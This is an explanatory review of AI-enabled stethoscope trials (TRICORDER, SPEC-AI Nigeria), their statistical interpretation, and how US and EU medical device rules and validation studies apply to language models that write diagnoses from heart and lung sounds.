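The Eko DUO has a microphone that records heart sounds and electrodes that record a simple electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. After a 15-second recording, three algorithms each return a yes or a no. The first checks for a low ejection fraction, a common cause of heart failure in which the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. The second checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to strokes, and the third checks for valve disease.

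The heart failure result probably owes little to sound. Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues (2024), who ran the Nigerian trial, explain in *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* that the algorithm was originally for hospital ECGs and that its developers retrained it for the stethoscope. It also returned results when the women held the device in their hands, which gives an ECG but no heart sounds. Atrial fibrillation shows up on an ECG too. Of the three results, only the one for valve disease depends on sound, usually a murmur. The two trials are therefore better evidence about how to test such a device than about how well software can interpret heart sounds.

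### TRICORDER: no more heart failure found

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 UK general practices either to receive the stethoscopes or to carry on as usual. The 96 practices that received them had 701,933 registered patients, and the other 109 had 851,242. A trial that randomises whole practices is called cluster-randomised.

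According to the trial's protocol, which Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) published under the same main title, the researchers intervened little after that. Each practice had one training session, and clinicians installed an app on their own phones. They also received a guideline, agreed with the local health authorities, on what to do after a positive result. They then decided for themselves whom to examine. The researchers never met the patients and took the outcomes from health records.

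The main outcome was the number of patients with a newly recorded diagnosis of heart failure. After 12 months, the rate in the practices with stethoscopes was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). In the UK, 70–80% of new heart failure is diagnosed after an emergency admission. The researchers had hoped that more patients would get their diagnosis from a GP instead, but they also found no difference in this outcome.

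The same paper also reports a much more favourable comparison, between patients whom a clinician had examined with the AI stethoscope and similar patients from the other practices. The table shows how many times more common each diagnosis was among those examined with the stethoscope.

| Condition | All patients, as randomised | Examined patients against similar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86–1.02) | 2.33 (1.28–4.26) |
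| Atrial fibrillation | No significant difference | 3.45 (2.24–5.32) |
| Valve disease | No significant difference | 1.92 (1.09–3.40) |

The team first made the results in the right-hand column public at a cardiology conference in August 2025, and news outlets reported that the stethoscope doubled diagnoses of heart failure. Euronews (2025) also wrongly reported that the 1.5 million patients in the trial had symptoms of heart failure; they were everyone registered at the practices. The trial had already ended by then, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), and only the choice of analysis changed between the conference and the paper. The paper puts the randomised comparison first, but the manufacturer's announcement, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), still leads with the results in the right-hand column.

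### Why the two analyses disagree

The left-hand column is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group their practice was randomly assigned to, whether or not anyone used the device on them. It estimates what would happen if a health service handed out these stethoscopes. The right-hand column is a per-protocol analysis, which counts only people who got the intended examination. It is meant to show the device's effect when it is used. The two results can differ for two very different reasons.

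The first is dilution. Let *f* be the share of a practice's heart failure diagnoses that would have come from the examined patients anyway, and let *k* be the factor by which the device multiplies diagnoses among those patients. The ratio for the whole practice is then

$$(1-f) + fk = 1 + f(k-1)$$

Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, so they used the device on at most 1.8% of registered patients. If those patients had only an average risk of heart failure, *f* would be 0.018, and a true *k* of 2.33 would give a ratio of 1.02 for the whole practice. A trial of this size couldn't detect an effect that small.

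But doctors listen to the hearts of patients who are breathless, elderly or already known to have heart trouble, rather than a random sample. If the examined patients would have accounted for 10% of a practice's heart failure diagnoses, more than doubling their rate (*k* = 2.33) would give an overall ratio of 1.13, far above the top of the randomised result's confidence interval. So low use can easily mask a small benefit, but is unlikely to mask one as large as the per-protocol analysis suggests. With *k* = 1.28, the bottom of that analysis's interval, the ratio would be 1.03, which is much easier to reconcile with the randomised result.

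The second reason is selection, which alone could produce all the results in the right-hand column. According to Lumley, the comparison patients had seen a clinician in person at least once, but not necessarily for anything that called for a stethoscope. To use made-up numbers, suppose that 300 of every 1,000 examined patients are breathless, against 100 of every 1,000 comparison patients, and that 5% of breathless people and 0.5% of others are diagnosed with heart failure within the year. That gives 18.5 diagnoses per 1,000 examined patients and 9.5 per 1,000 comparison patients, so the rate would be nearly twice as high among examined patients even if the stethoscope made no difference.

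The researchers tried to prevent this by matching patients on information in their records. Matching can account for age and known illnesses, but a doctor's hunch that someone looks unwell often isn't written down. The researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their records, and the rest may have differed from them.

The share of false alarms gives a rough indication of how selectively doctors used the device. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that about two thirds of the patients flagged for heart failure did not have it (a positive predictive value of about one third). O'Hare's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* describes an earlier London study of more than 1,000 patients, in which the heart failure algorithm had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80%. With those figures, and with heart failure in 2% of adults,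 only about one flag in 12 would be right. For one in three to be right, about 10% of the people examined would need to have the condition. Either the device raised fewer false alarms than in the earlier study, or doctors were using it on people far more likely than average to have heart failure.

Two features of the main outcome would also have made a real benefit harder to see. First, the algorithm detects a low ejection fraction, but the researchers counted every kind of heart failure, including those with a normal ejection fraction, because GPs record the subtypes inconsistently. Second, patients with a positive result need a blood test and usually an ultrasound scan of the heart before they can be diagnosed. According to the protocol, only 10% of patients get through that process on time.

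### How often anyone used it

The research team's main explanation for why heart failure diagnoses did not rise is that many doctors didn't use the device consistently, according to Medcalf's article for Imperial College London, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. The trial can't establish this, because it didn't randomise practices to heavy or light use.

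Use was uneven. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope by the twelfth month. Digital Health reports that 70% had either stopped or used it infrequently. Five practices made 34% of all the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth. Clinicians had to enter the results into the patient's record by hand, and they ranked a link to the record system above payment as a way to encourage use.

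Total use, however, was higher than the researchers had planned for. In the protocol, they assumed at least 60 examinations per practice per year, but the average was about 133. They also assumed that new heart failure diagnoses would rise from about 17 per practice to about 22. If both assumptions refer to a year, they expected the device to produce one extra diagnosis for every 12 people examined, which was optimistic no matter how keen doctors were to use it.

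The protocol allowed the researchers to retrain staff or move the stethoscopes elsewhere if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month at the six-month check. Over the year the average was about 11, because the few heavy users raised it. The share of practices that had made no recording in the past month would have been a better sign of low use.

Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with EAGLE, a US trial of software that reads ECGs. The software ran automatically on every ECG, and doctors received the result through the record system. Diagnoses of low ejection fraction rose, with an odds ratio of 1.32. The two trials took place in different countries with different patients, so comparing them can't prove that automatic delivery made the difference, but the contrast fits with what the UK clinicians said about the extra steps.

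### SPEC-AI Nigeria: twice as many weak hearts found

Some women develop heart failure late in pregnancy or in the months after giving birth. It's easy to miss because breathlessness and swollen legs are also common in healthy pregnancies. Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world, about 1 in 100 deliveries. Adedinsewo and colleagues randomised 1,232 women who were pregnant or had given birth in the past year, at six Nigerian hospitals, and analysed the 1,195 who completed the first visit.

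Study staff recorded each of the 587 women in the screening group with the stethoscope in three positions, two on the chest and one in the hands. A positive result in any position counted as a positive screen. The 608 women in the control group had an ordinary ECG and any other care their doctors chose. They also received an AI estimate of their age and sex from the ECG, so that AI was used in both groups.

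The reference standard was an echocardiogram showing an ejection fraction below 50%. Every woman in the screening group had one at the start, regardless of her stethoscope result. The researchers counted a case in this group only if the screen was also positive, so that the software wasn't credited with cases found only by the echocardiogram. By the end they had counted 24 cases (4.1%) in the screening group and 12 (2.0%) in the control group, an odds ratio of 2.12 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). One additional woman was diagnosed for every 47 screened. The researchers also tested an AI reading of an ordinary hospital ECG, which found 20 cases, but its advantage over usual care was not statistically significant.

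Scanning everyone in the screening group made it possible to count what the stethoscope missed, which the UK trial's records could not show. At the first visit, 23 women with usable recordings had a low ejection fraction and the stethoscope flagged 22 of them. It also flagged 100 women whose hearts were pumping normally. Much of that came from the rule that any positive counts:

| A screen is positive if | Weak hearts flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
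|---|---|---|---|
| The angled chest recording is positive | 20 of 23 | 45 of 539 | 31% |
| Any of the three recordings is positive | 22 of 23 | 100 of 557 | 18% |

Accepting any positive result identified two more women with the condition but more than doubled the false alarms. That is probably worthwhile for a dangerous and treatable condition, if the hospital has enough scanners.

The doubling is harder to interpret than the accuracy figures, because the two groups differed in more than the stethoscope. Every woman who screened positive in the first group got her scan as part of the study. In the control group, a doctor had to suspect a problem and order the scan, and the woman might have had to pay for it and come back another day. A hospital that bought the stethoscope without guaranteeing scans would probably find fewer than 24 cases. If weak hearts were equally common in both groups,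 usual care found about half of them, but the trial doesn't show whether doctors failed to suspect the others or patients couldn't afford the test.

The software still flagged women with weak hearts more often than chance would. It flagged 122 women, and if the hospitals had scanned that many at random, they would have expected to find about 5 weak hearts instead of 22. This check matters for any trial that counts diagnoses, because even a device that flagged people at random would lead to more scans and so to some more diagnoses. Lumley concedes that TRICORDER should probably have used a measure of diagnostic accuracy as its main outcome.

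More diagnoses did not visibly improve outcomes. Complications were equally common in both groups. Twelve women died in the screening group and three in the control group, a statistically significant difference. A 15-second recording is very unlikely to have caused these deaths, and most of the excess deaths were from kidney failure, infections or unknown causes. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that families in the screening group knew the study staff better and were more willing to report a death by phone. Their counts support this. They learned of four deaths in the screening group and two in the control group from hospital records, and of eight and one from phone calls. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers examined several outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons. The trial, which left treatment entirely to the women's own doctors, gives no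 evidence that screening saved lives.

### How accurately the software hears valve disease

The study closest to a test of listening compared an AI-enabled digital stethoscope with a traditional one in 357 patients aged 50 or over at three primary care sites. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that the AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3% for moderate-to-severe valve disease, against 46.2% for the traditional one. Its specificity was lower, at 86.9% against 95.6%.

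Only 13 patients had audible valve disease, so the sensitivities mean that the AI caught 12 of them and the doctors caught 6. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 13 runs from 64% to nearly 100%. If the other 344 patients count as free of the disease, the AI raised about 45 false alarms and the doctors about 15. Trained coordinators, not GPs, used the AI stethoscope. Several authors were current or former employees of its manufacturer.

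The word "audible" also matters, because most of the people with significant valve disease in Davidsen and colleagues' study had no murmur that doctors could hear. Software that detects murmurs will miss most such cases, however good it is. *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening* instead describes a network trained on heart recordings from 1,767 UK patients, labelled by echocardiogram result regardless of whether anyone had heard a murmur. The AUC was 0.83, and the network caught 98% of severe aortic stenosis and 94% of severe mitral valve leaks. It will presumably do worse on milder disease, which is more common and quieter.

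Anyone training a free-text model faces the same choice of labels. A model trained on listeners' descriptions can at best learn to describe what listeners hear. To name a valve disease reliably, it needs training on recordings from patients whose valves someone has looked at.

### From a yes or no to a paragraph

The developers of CaReAQA, StethoLM and HealthCUES report no prospective trials with patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials, including TRICORDER and SPEC-AI Nigeria, and only one tested a large language model. That trial is the closest equivalent in cardiology, though it involved no body sounds. Specialists compared assessments of 107 patients who might have had an inherited heart muscle disease, which cardiologists had written with and without the model's help. They preferred the assisted version 46.7%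 of the time and the unassisted one 32.7% of the time.

That trial measured whether specialists liked the text, which is a much weaker outcome than whether the diagnosis was right. Researchers would understandably settle for it, because the scores for StethoLM's reports changed a great deal with the choice of judge, and a trial's main outcome can't depend that heavily on the judge.

Trials of free-text diagnoses could reuse much of the design of the two stethoscope trials. Researchers could enrol patients before anyone knows who is ill, as both trials did, so that healthy people and uncertain cases are included. They could give everyone the reference test, as in Nigeria, to count missed disease as well as false alarms. They could also log every use at each practice, which may matter even more for free text because a paragraph takes longer to read than a yes or no, and UK clinicians found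 even three yes-or-no results too much trouble. A model that wrote its paragraph straight into the patient's record would remove that obstacle, but it would also add any crackle it had invented, and the next doctor might think a colleague had heard it.

Free-text diagnoses are harder to score than fixed outputs. A scan can show whether a yes-or-no answer about ejection fraction is right, but a sentence such as "Harsh systolic murmur at the apex, consistent with moderate mitral regurgitation; no crackles" makes at least six claims, about the murmur's quality, timing and location, the disease, its severity, and the absence of crackles. An echocardiogram can check the disease and its severity. For most of the rest, the best available reference is a panel of listeners, who often disagree. If each of the six claims were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sentence would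 be right 53% of the time. In practice the errors would tend to occur together, so the figure would be higher, but a trial would still need to specify in advance which claims count.

It would also need a rule for what the text leaves out. The Eko DUO gives a result about valve disease unless the recording is too poor, and Adedinsewo and colleagues counted poor recordings as negative. If a free-text report describes the lungs but doesn't mention the heart, the researchers have to decide whether to count that as "no murmur", as a refusal or as nothing at all, and each choice would give a different sensitivity.

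Users of a fixed-output device also don't have to word a question, so differences in wording can't affect its results. On the RA-QA benchmark, the same model did far better at confirming a diagnosis than at naming one. If TRICORDER's 972 clinical users had typed questions to a free-text model, some would have asked "Is there a murmur?" and others "What's wrong with this patient's heart?", and the trial would in effect have tested many different systems at once. Researchers testing a free-text model could avoid this by fixing the question, or at least by recording every question and analysing the common types separately.

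Asking a free-text model repeated questions about the same recording would also increase false alarms. In Nigeria, taking the most alarming result from three recording positions more than doubled the stethoscope's false alarms. Similarly, a worried doctor using a free-text model might ask about crackles, then fluid on the lungs, then heart failure, and act on whichever answer sounded most alarming. The doctor could ask any number of questions, and each one could produce another false finding.

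## How medical device rules apply to software that interprets body sounds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a product that writes "crackles suggest pneumonia" from a recording as a medical device, even if only doctors read the sentence. Its maker will usually have to convince the agency that it is safe and effective before selling it. Deciding what to test is harder, because the FDA judges a device by its intended use, and a model that answers any question has no obvious intended use.

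### Why analysing the sound makes it a device

US law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts software that helps clinicians make decisions, if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. FDA published this guidance on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

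Two products could use the same language model and write the same sentence from different inputs. In the first, a doctor listens to the patient's chest and types in the findings, including crackles. In the second, the software analyses a recording of the chest sounds.

| Condition for exemption | Doctor types in the findings | Software analyses the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body | Met | Not met |
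| Works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines | Met | Not met |
| Supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | Met by a list of possible diagnoses | Met by a list, but not by one specific diagnosis |
| Lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying on it | Depends on what the maker discloses | Depends on that and on whether the user can interpret the sound |

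Software has to meet all four conditions to be exempt, so the second product is a device no matter how well it explains its answer. The FDA treats software for X-rays and scans the same way, regulating software that analyses the image even though software that drafts a report from a radiologist's written findings can be exempt.

If software fails only the third condition, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when just one diagnosis is clinically appropriate. This policy doesn't cover products that analyse sound, because they fail the first condition.

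The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing how they developed and validated the software, and by having its output flag missing or corrupted data. StethoLM fails to flag missing data when it writes a diagnosis without a recording. A doctor also can't properly review its explanations if they cite sounds that the model inferred from the diagnosis instead of the recording.

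The FDA's examples of devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from sound waves "captured when users cough or recite certain sentences". The example doesn't depend on the type of microphone. This weakens the argument a maker might make that a cough recorded on a phone isn't a medical signal because a phone isn't a medical measuring system. The example would also cover a test that uses the spoken sentence from the UK COVID-19 study.

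Cautious wording doesn't exempt software from device rules either. In another pair of FDA examples, one program diagnoses atrial fibrillation from a series of heartbeat intervals, and the other reports only a possible irregularity and recommends further tests. The FDA counts both as devices. "Crackles suggest pneumonia" is hedged in a similar way to the second program's report.

The guidance is not binding, but the FDA kept the cough example while trying to loosen its rules. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had objected that the 2022 version imposed conditions not found in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner wanted the revision to cut unnecessary regulation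 and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment.

HealthCUES is harder to classify. It analyses a sound, so it can't use the exemption, but it needs one only if its purpose is medical. Its developers claim that it provides information rather than a diagnosis. That claim is reasonable when the software prompts an agent to ask about a cough, but less convincing when the agent flags a "barking cough" for a nurse to review, which is close to the FDA's example of reporting a possible irregular heartbeat.

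European Union and UK law also define a device by the purpose its manufacturer intends. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, puts software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent body must assess devices in these classes before they go on sale. Software that reports "crackles suggest pneumonia" would fall under this rule too, since its purpose is to inform a diagnosis.

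### What the maker has to show

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest need full premarket approval. For a device of low to moderate risk, the maker can usually file a 510(k) notification, arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no comparable device exists, the maker can apply through the De Novo route, as ResApp Health did unsuccessfully with its cough app.

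A maker of free-text software may be unable to use the 510(k) route. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), which FDA wrote for an advisory committee, considers a generative product with the same intended use as an older, non-generative one. FDA thought the new technology would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, which would rule out the equivalence that 510(k) clearance requires. So a model that describes murmurs in sentences might not be cleared on the basis of its similarity to a yes-or-no murmur detector.

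The FDA also asked the committee how to measure the performance of generative devices. One measure it suggested for text was comparison with a reference text, which is what BERTScore does. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee recommended sensitivity and specificity for diagnostic devices. It also wanted to see hallucination rates, uncertainty estimates, the severity of errors, and whether the device gives the same result when someone repeats the test. The developers have not published all of these for CaReAQA, StethoLM or HealthCUES.

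The FDA wants to know how developers trained the underlying language model and on what data, but the company that built the model may not disclose this to the device maker. The committee accepted that providing this information would be difficult and recommended that device makers give as much detail as possible.

### An intended use for a model that answers anything

Intended use is the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer it from their claims, the product's design and how they distribute it. One sentence can state the intended use of the Eko DUO's valve disease algorithm by naming the condition, the patients and the users, and a study can measure how often its yes-or-no answers are right. StethoLM's developers trained it on seven types of task, but a free-text interface lets users ask for others, such as which antibiotic to prescribe.

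The model can also go beyond its intended use without the user asking it to. The FDA gives the example of a product that summarises a patient's visit to a doctor. If the model adds a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned, the product has gone from summarising to diagnosing. StethoLM did something similar when it added that the sounds suggested a respiratory disease, although the reference answer was just "Abnormal". If the FDA had authorised it only to sort recordings into normal and abnormal, that addition would have been an untested diagnostic claim.

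In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in which it asks the public how to handle such products. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. The comment period closed on 19 October.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) rates each function of a product on two scales. The first runs from information that doesn't direct the user, through information that does, to actions under a clinician's supervision and finally full autonomy. The second is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. "Crackles at the right base" would be near the bottom of the first scale and "start antibiotics today" higher up, and the same model can produce both, perhaps in the same conversation.

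According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA notes that a conversation can start with general information and become more directive as it goes on. The agency is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for professionals, because patients are less able to judge an answer. By that reasoning, a model for clinics with no skilled listener should face closer scrutiny than the same model for lung specialists.

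Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the two scales don't determine whether a function is a device, how much evidence each combination of directiveness and harm would require, or how the combinations correspond to the three existing risk classes. The cough example settles the first question for diagnosis from sound, but not the other two. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

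### UpDoc: conversation around a fixed calculation

The FDA has authorised at least one product that its maker says uses large language models to talk to patients. The product, UpDoc, helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 as a class II device, under a regulation that is named for lung-function calculators but also covers drug-dose calculators.

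Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) examines the public record on UpDoc, an LLM-enabled device that gives insulin instructions. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices through the FDA. UpDoc has one component for conversation and another for clinical decisions. A health professional sets the dosing rules, glucose targets and safety limits, and the software calculates the insulin instructions from them. UpDoc's FDA submission included no clinical testing and relied on equivalence to an older insulin-dosing system.

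UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind, but Innolitics couldn't tell whether the announcement referred to the device cleared in December or to a newer version. The public record for the December clearance doesn't identify a language model, so it is weak evidence about how the FDA assesses generated text.

The design is still a useful precedent. If UpDoc works as Innolitics thinks, the main risk is that the language model misinterprets what a patient reports, such as a glucose reading, and passes the wrong number to the calculation. A developer can test for that by comparing the number spoken with the number recorded. In StethoLM, the language model helps interpret the sound and then writes the diagnosis, so there is no separate calculation to check.

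A body-sound product could copy UpDoc's design, with a tested classifier deciding whether there is a murmur and a language model putting the result into words. A simple system of this kind mostly did worse than CaReAQA in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so for now a developer who chose this design might have to give up some accuracy to get a product that is easier to test.

### Four ways to set limits

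The simplest way to limit an open-ended model is to restrict the questions it will answer. In 2024 the FDA suggested that controls on inputs and outputs could let makers use existing test methods. A stethoscope app could replace the text box with three buttons, for example "Is there a murmur?", "Are there crackles?" and "Is this recording good enough?" This would also remove any hints in users' own questions.

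One objection to restricting the questions is that answering varied questions was among the main reasons for using free text. Restricting them also doesn't control what the model adds to its answers. If the app keeps the text box and relies on the model to refuse unsuitable questions, its maker will have to test the refusals. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), such a test under the FDA's discussion paper would include attempts to trick or manipulate the model and long conversations that drift off topic. A model that refused too many legitimate questions would also fail.

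A stricter approach is to limit the text to a fixed set of claims. For products that hold conversations, Innolitics recommends turning what the user says into structured fields and leaving the clinical decision to fixed rules. The equivalent for body sounds would be a list of permitted findings, with software that blocks any sentence containing any other finding. Suppose the list has 4 sounds, 6 chest positions and 8 diagnoses. The model could combine them into 192 statements, but the maker would only have to validate 18 items and check whether the combinations make sense.

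Restricting the model to a list of permitted claims is the most direct protection against untested claims, but the model could still make a permitted claim that is false. For example, the list would include "crackles", and the model could report crackles that aren't there. The list would also exclude most explanations and comparisons, leaving something close to a fixed output written as a sentence. That seems acceptable for a first product, since reference standards exist for few of the other claims a model might make.

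The model itself can still change under either kind of limit. A predetermined change control plan lets a maker agree certain future changes, and how it will test them, with the FDA in advance, so it doesn't need a new submission each time. The advisory committee supported such plans for generative devices, and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc includes one. According to Innolitics, any change under UpDoc's plan must leave the fixed dosing logic intact.

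A plan covers changes the maker knows about. If the product sends recordings to another company's model over the internet, that company can update the model at any time without notice. Innolitics proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch this. The test would reveal a changed model but miss a new stethoscope or a different mix of patients, because the test recordings would stay the same. Developers can avoid unannounced updates by keeping their own copy of an open-weight model, as CaReAQA did with Llama.

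The most disputed proposal is to accept less evidence before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA asks whether it should do this for generative devices, and the monitoring options it lists include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for drift. Innolitics strongly supports the proposal. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted, and that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company. Innolitics stands to gain because it sells services to the companies that would benefit.

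Lenz doubts that the FDA would do this. Its guidance on some other devices already allows data collected after release to fill certain gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in practice. Her more basic objection is that the paper doesn't explain how makers should specify what a generative device is supposed to do. Without a specification, a maker can't set a pass mark before or after release. Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the 2024 committee that generative devices need stricter requirements than existing ones.

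For body sounds, monitoring after release is a poor substitute for testing before it. Suppose 3% of a model's reports contain an invented finding and a group of clinics produces 1,000 reports a week. By the first quarterly review, about 390 invented findings would be in patients' records. A random sample of 100 reports would have a 95% chance of including at least one, but someone would have to listen to the recordings to notice it. Finding missed disease would also require reference tests on patients the model had classified as healthy.

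A maker could use another language model as the reviewer. The FDA's paper would require such a judge to be as independent as a human expert, which Innolitics takes as a sign that the agency will accept one. But independence is not enough, because StethoLM's scores varied widely even between judges its developers had not built. A maker would also have to show that the judge's judgments match those of clinicians who have heard the recordings.

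### What a "not for clinical use" notice does

StethoLM and CaReAQA both state that their models are not for clinical use. Such notices carry some legal weight because a product's intended use depends partly on what the people responsible for it say about it. The circumstances support the notices in these two cases, because the developers published the models with research papers and don't sell them to clinics.

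A notice counts for much less when other evidence contradicts it. The FDA can also look at a product's design and distribution, so a company that sold a "research only" cough app to clinics, with a "Diagnose" button, could hardly rely on the label. The agency takes a similar view of individual answers in its discussion paper. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* advises companies that substance and context will matter more than labelling, and Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive.

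The notice on a research model also doesn't protect a company that builds a product on it. If a start-up put StethoLM into an app for diagnosing pneumonia, the app would have its own intended use, and the start-up would be responsible for its safety. The FDA applies the same principle to ordinary software that device makers buy. The maker is still responsible for the finished device, even though it doesn't control how that software develops.

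General-purpose chatbots are the largest gap. The FDA says that the foundation models behind them are generally not intended as devices, but also that software giving patients a diagnosis specific to them is a device it intends to regulate. A chatbot that accepts a recording of a cough and replies "this sounds like bronchitis" gives such a diagnosis, even if its maker did not intend it as a device. Advertising the feature would make the company's intent clear, but if users discovered it for themselves, the company could argue that it had never offered a diagnostic product. Covington criticises the 2026 paper for not explaining which generative functions count as devices.

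Companies often judge for themselves whether the device rules cover their software. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives personalised wellness advice. According to MedTech Dive, the company said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA before release. Wellness advice may well fall outside the device rules, but a company could not make that argument for a sentence that names pneumonia.

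A notice also doesn't help a doctor who uploads a patient's recording to a research model on her own initiative. Intended use depends on the intent of those responsible for the product, so her decision alone probably doesn't make the model a device, and no regulator will have checked the answer she gets. If she pastes that answer into the patient's record, the notice on the project's web page isn't copied with it. The advisory committee suggested a label that accompanies generated text, so that the next doctor would at least know that a finding such as crackles came from a model.

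## A validation plan for one sentence of diagnostic text

Suppose a woman comes to a general practice short of breath. The doctor records her lungs with a digital stethoscope, and an audio-language model generates the sentence "Fine crackles at both lung bases, suggesting heart failure." The bases are the lowest parts of the lungs, where fluid from a failing heart tends to collect. If the sentence is right, she needs treatment soon, but if the recording contains no crackles, the doctor may look for a heart problem and miss an infection or a blood clot.

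A developer could test a model's diagnostic sentences in four stages: bench tests on stored recordings, an accuracy study in new patients, an experiment on how doctors use the text, and a randomised trial of patients' outcomes, followed by monitoring. The later stages cost far more than the early ones, so a model should pass each stage before the developer pays for the next.

### Three claims, three reference standards

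The sentence makes claims about a sound, a place and a cause, and no single test can check all three.

| Claim | Reference standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine crackles | A panel of listeners who hear the same recording | Listeners disagree |
| At both lung bases | The chest position logged for each recording | The user may log the wrong position |
| Suggesting heart failure | An echocardiogram together with a clinical diagnosis | Costly, and partly a matter of judgement |

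The location is the easiest claim to check. The patient needs at least one recording from each base, since nobody can assess both sides from a single recording. If the software passes the logged positions to the model as text, the model can copy them without using the sound, so the claim should count as right only if the panel hears crackles in both recordings.

An echocardiogram alone isn't enough to verify the third claim, because some people with heart failure have a normal ejection fraction and some people with a weak heart have no symptoms. Two or more doctors should make the diagnosis from the scan, blood tests, symptoms and the course of the illness over the following months. They must not see the model's sentence, because a crackle the model invented could then influence the diagnosis used to check that sentence.

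The third claim can be wrong even when the first two are right. Arts and colleagues pooled six studies of breathless patients in emergency departments and found that crackles had a positive likelihood ratio of 1.8 for heart failure, meaning that hearing crackles multiplies the odds by 1.8. If 10% of breathless adults in general practice have heart failure, crackles raise the odds from 1:9 to 1.8:9, a probability of about 17%, so five out of six patients with real crackles would have some other problem.

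Crackles are also a poor way to rule out heart failure. Melbye and colleagues note that crackles are often absent in chronic heart failure, and that blood tests for natriuretic peptides, hormones that a strained heart releases, are more useful. Mant, Doust and colleagues (2009), in *Systematic review and individual patient data meta-analysis of diagnosis of heart failure*, recommended this blood test over an electrocardiogram in primary care. The accuracy study should therefore compare the sentence about heart failure with the blood test, because a sentence that adds nothing to the test would be hard to justify wherever the test is available.

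### How well listeners agree about crackles

Raw agreement between listeners can be misleading when most recordings are normal. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of recordings on which two listeners agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the Tromsø survey of Norwegian adults, Aviles-Solis and colleagues found that observers agreed on whether there were crackles during inhalation in 96.5% of 24,198 recordings, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Because crackles were so rare, two observers who nearly always answered "no" would have agreed about 93.5% of the time by chance.

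Other studies found similar values. In Aviles-Solis, Vanbelle and colleagues' *International perception of lung sounds*, 28 observers classified 120 recordings that they could hear and see as spectrograms. The observers worked in seven groups of four, including general practitioners from four countries, lung specialists, researchers and medical students. Kappa for crackles ranged from 0.20 to 0.58 across the groups, with a median of 0.49. The Russian doctors agreed less than other groups, perhaps partly because they were used to different terms.

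The word "fine" adds another source of disagreement. *Validity of Lung Ultrasound*, which studied patients on a hospital ward, reported a kappa of 0.68 for fine crackles but only 0.18 for coarse ones. The value for fine crackles is encouraging for the example sentence, but the value for coarse crackles suggests that a listener who is unsure which kind they are hearing will get little help from a colleague. The panel should therefore judge separately whether crackles are present and, if so, which kind they are.

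Disagreement between listeners limits how accurate a model can appear. Experts in the international study agreed about crackles 86% of the time. If two such listeners are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 92% of the time. A perfect model graded against one of them would then score only 92%, because the listener would be wrong in the other 8% of cases. In the group that agreed least, at 65%, the same calculation gives each listener an accuracy of about 77%.

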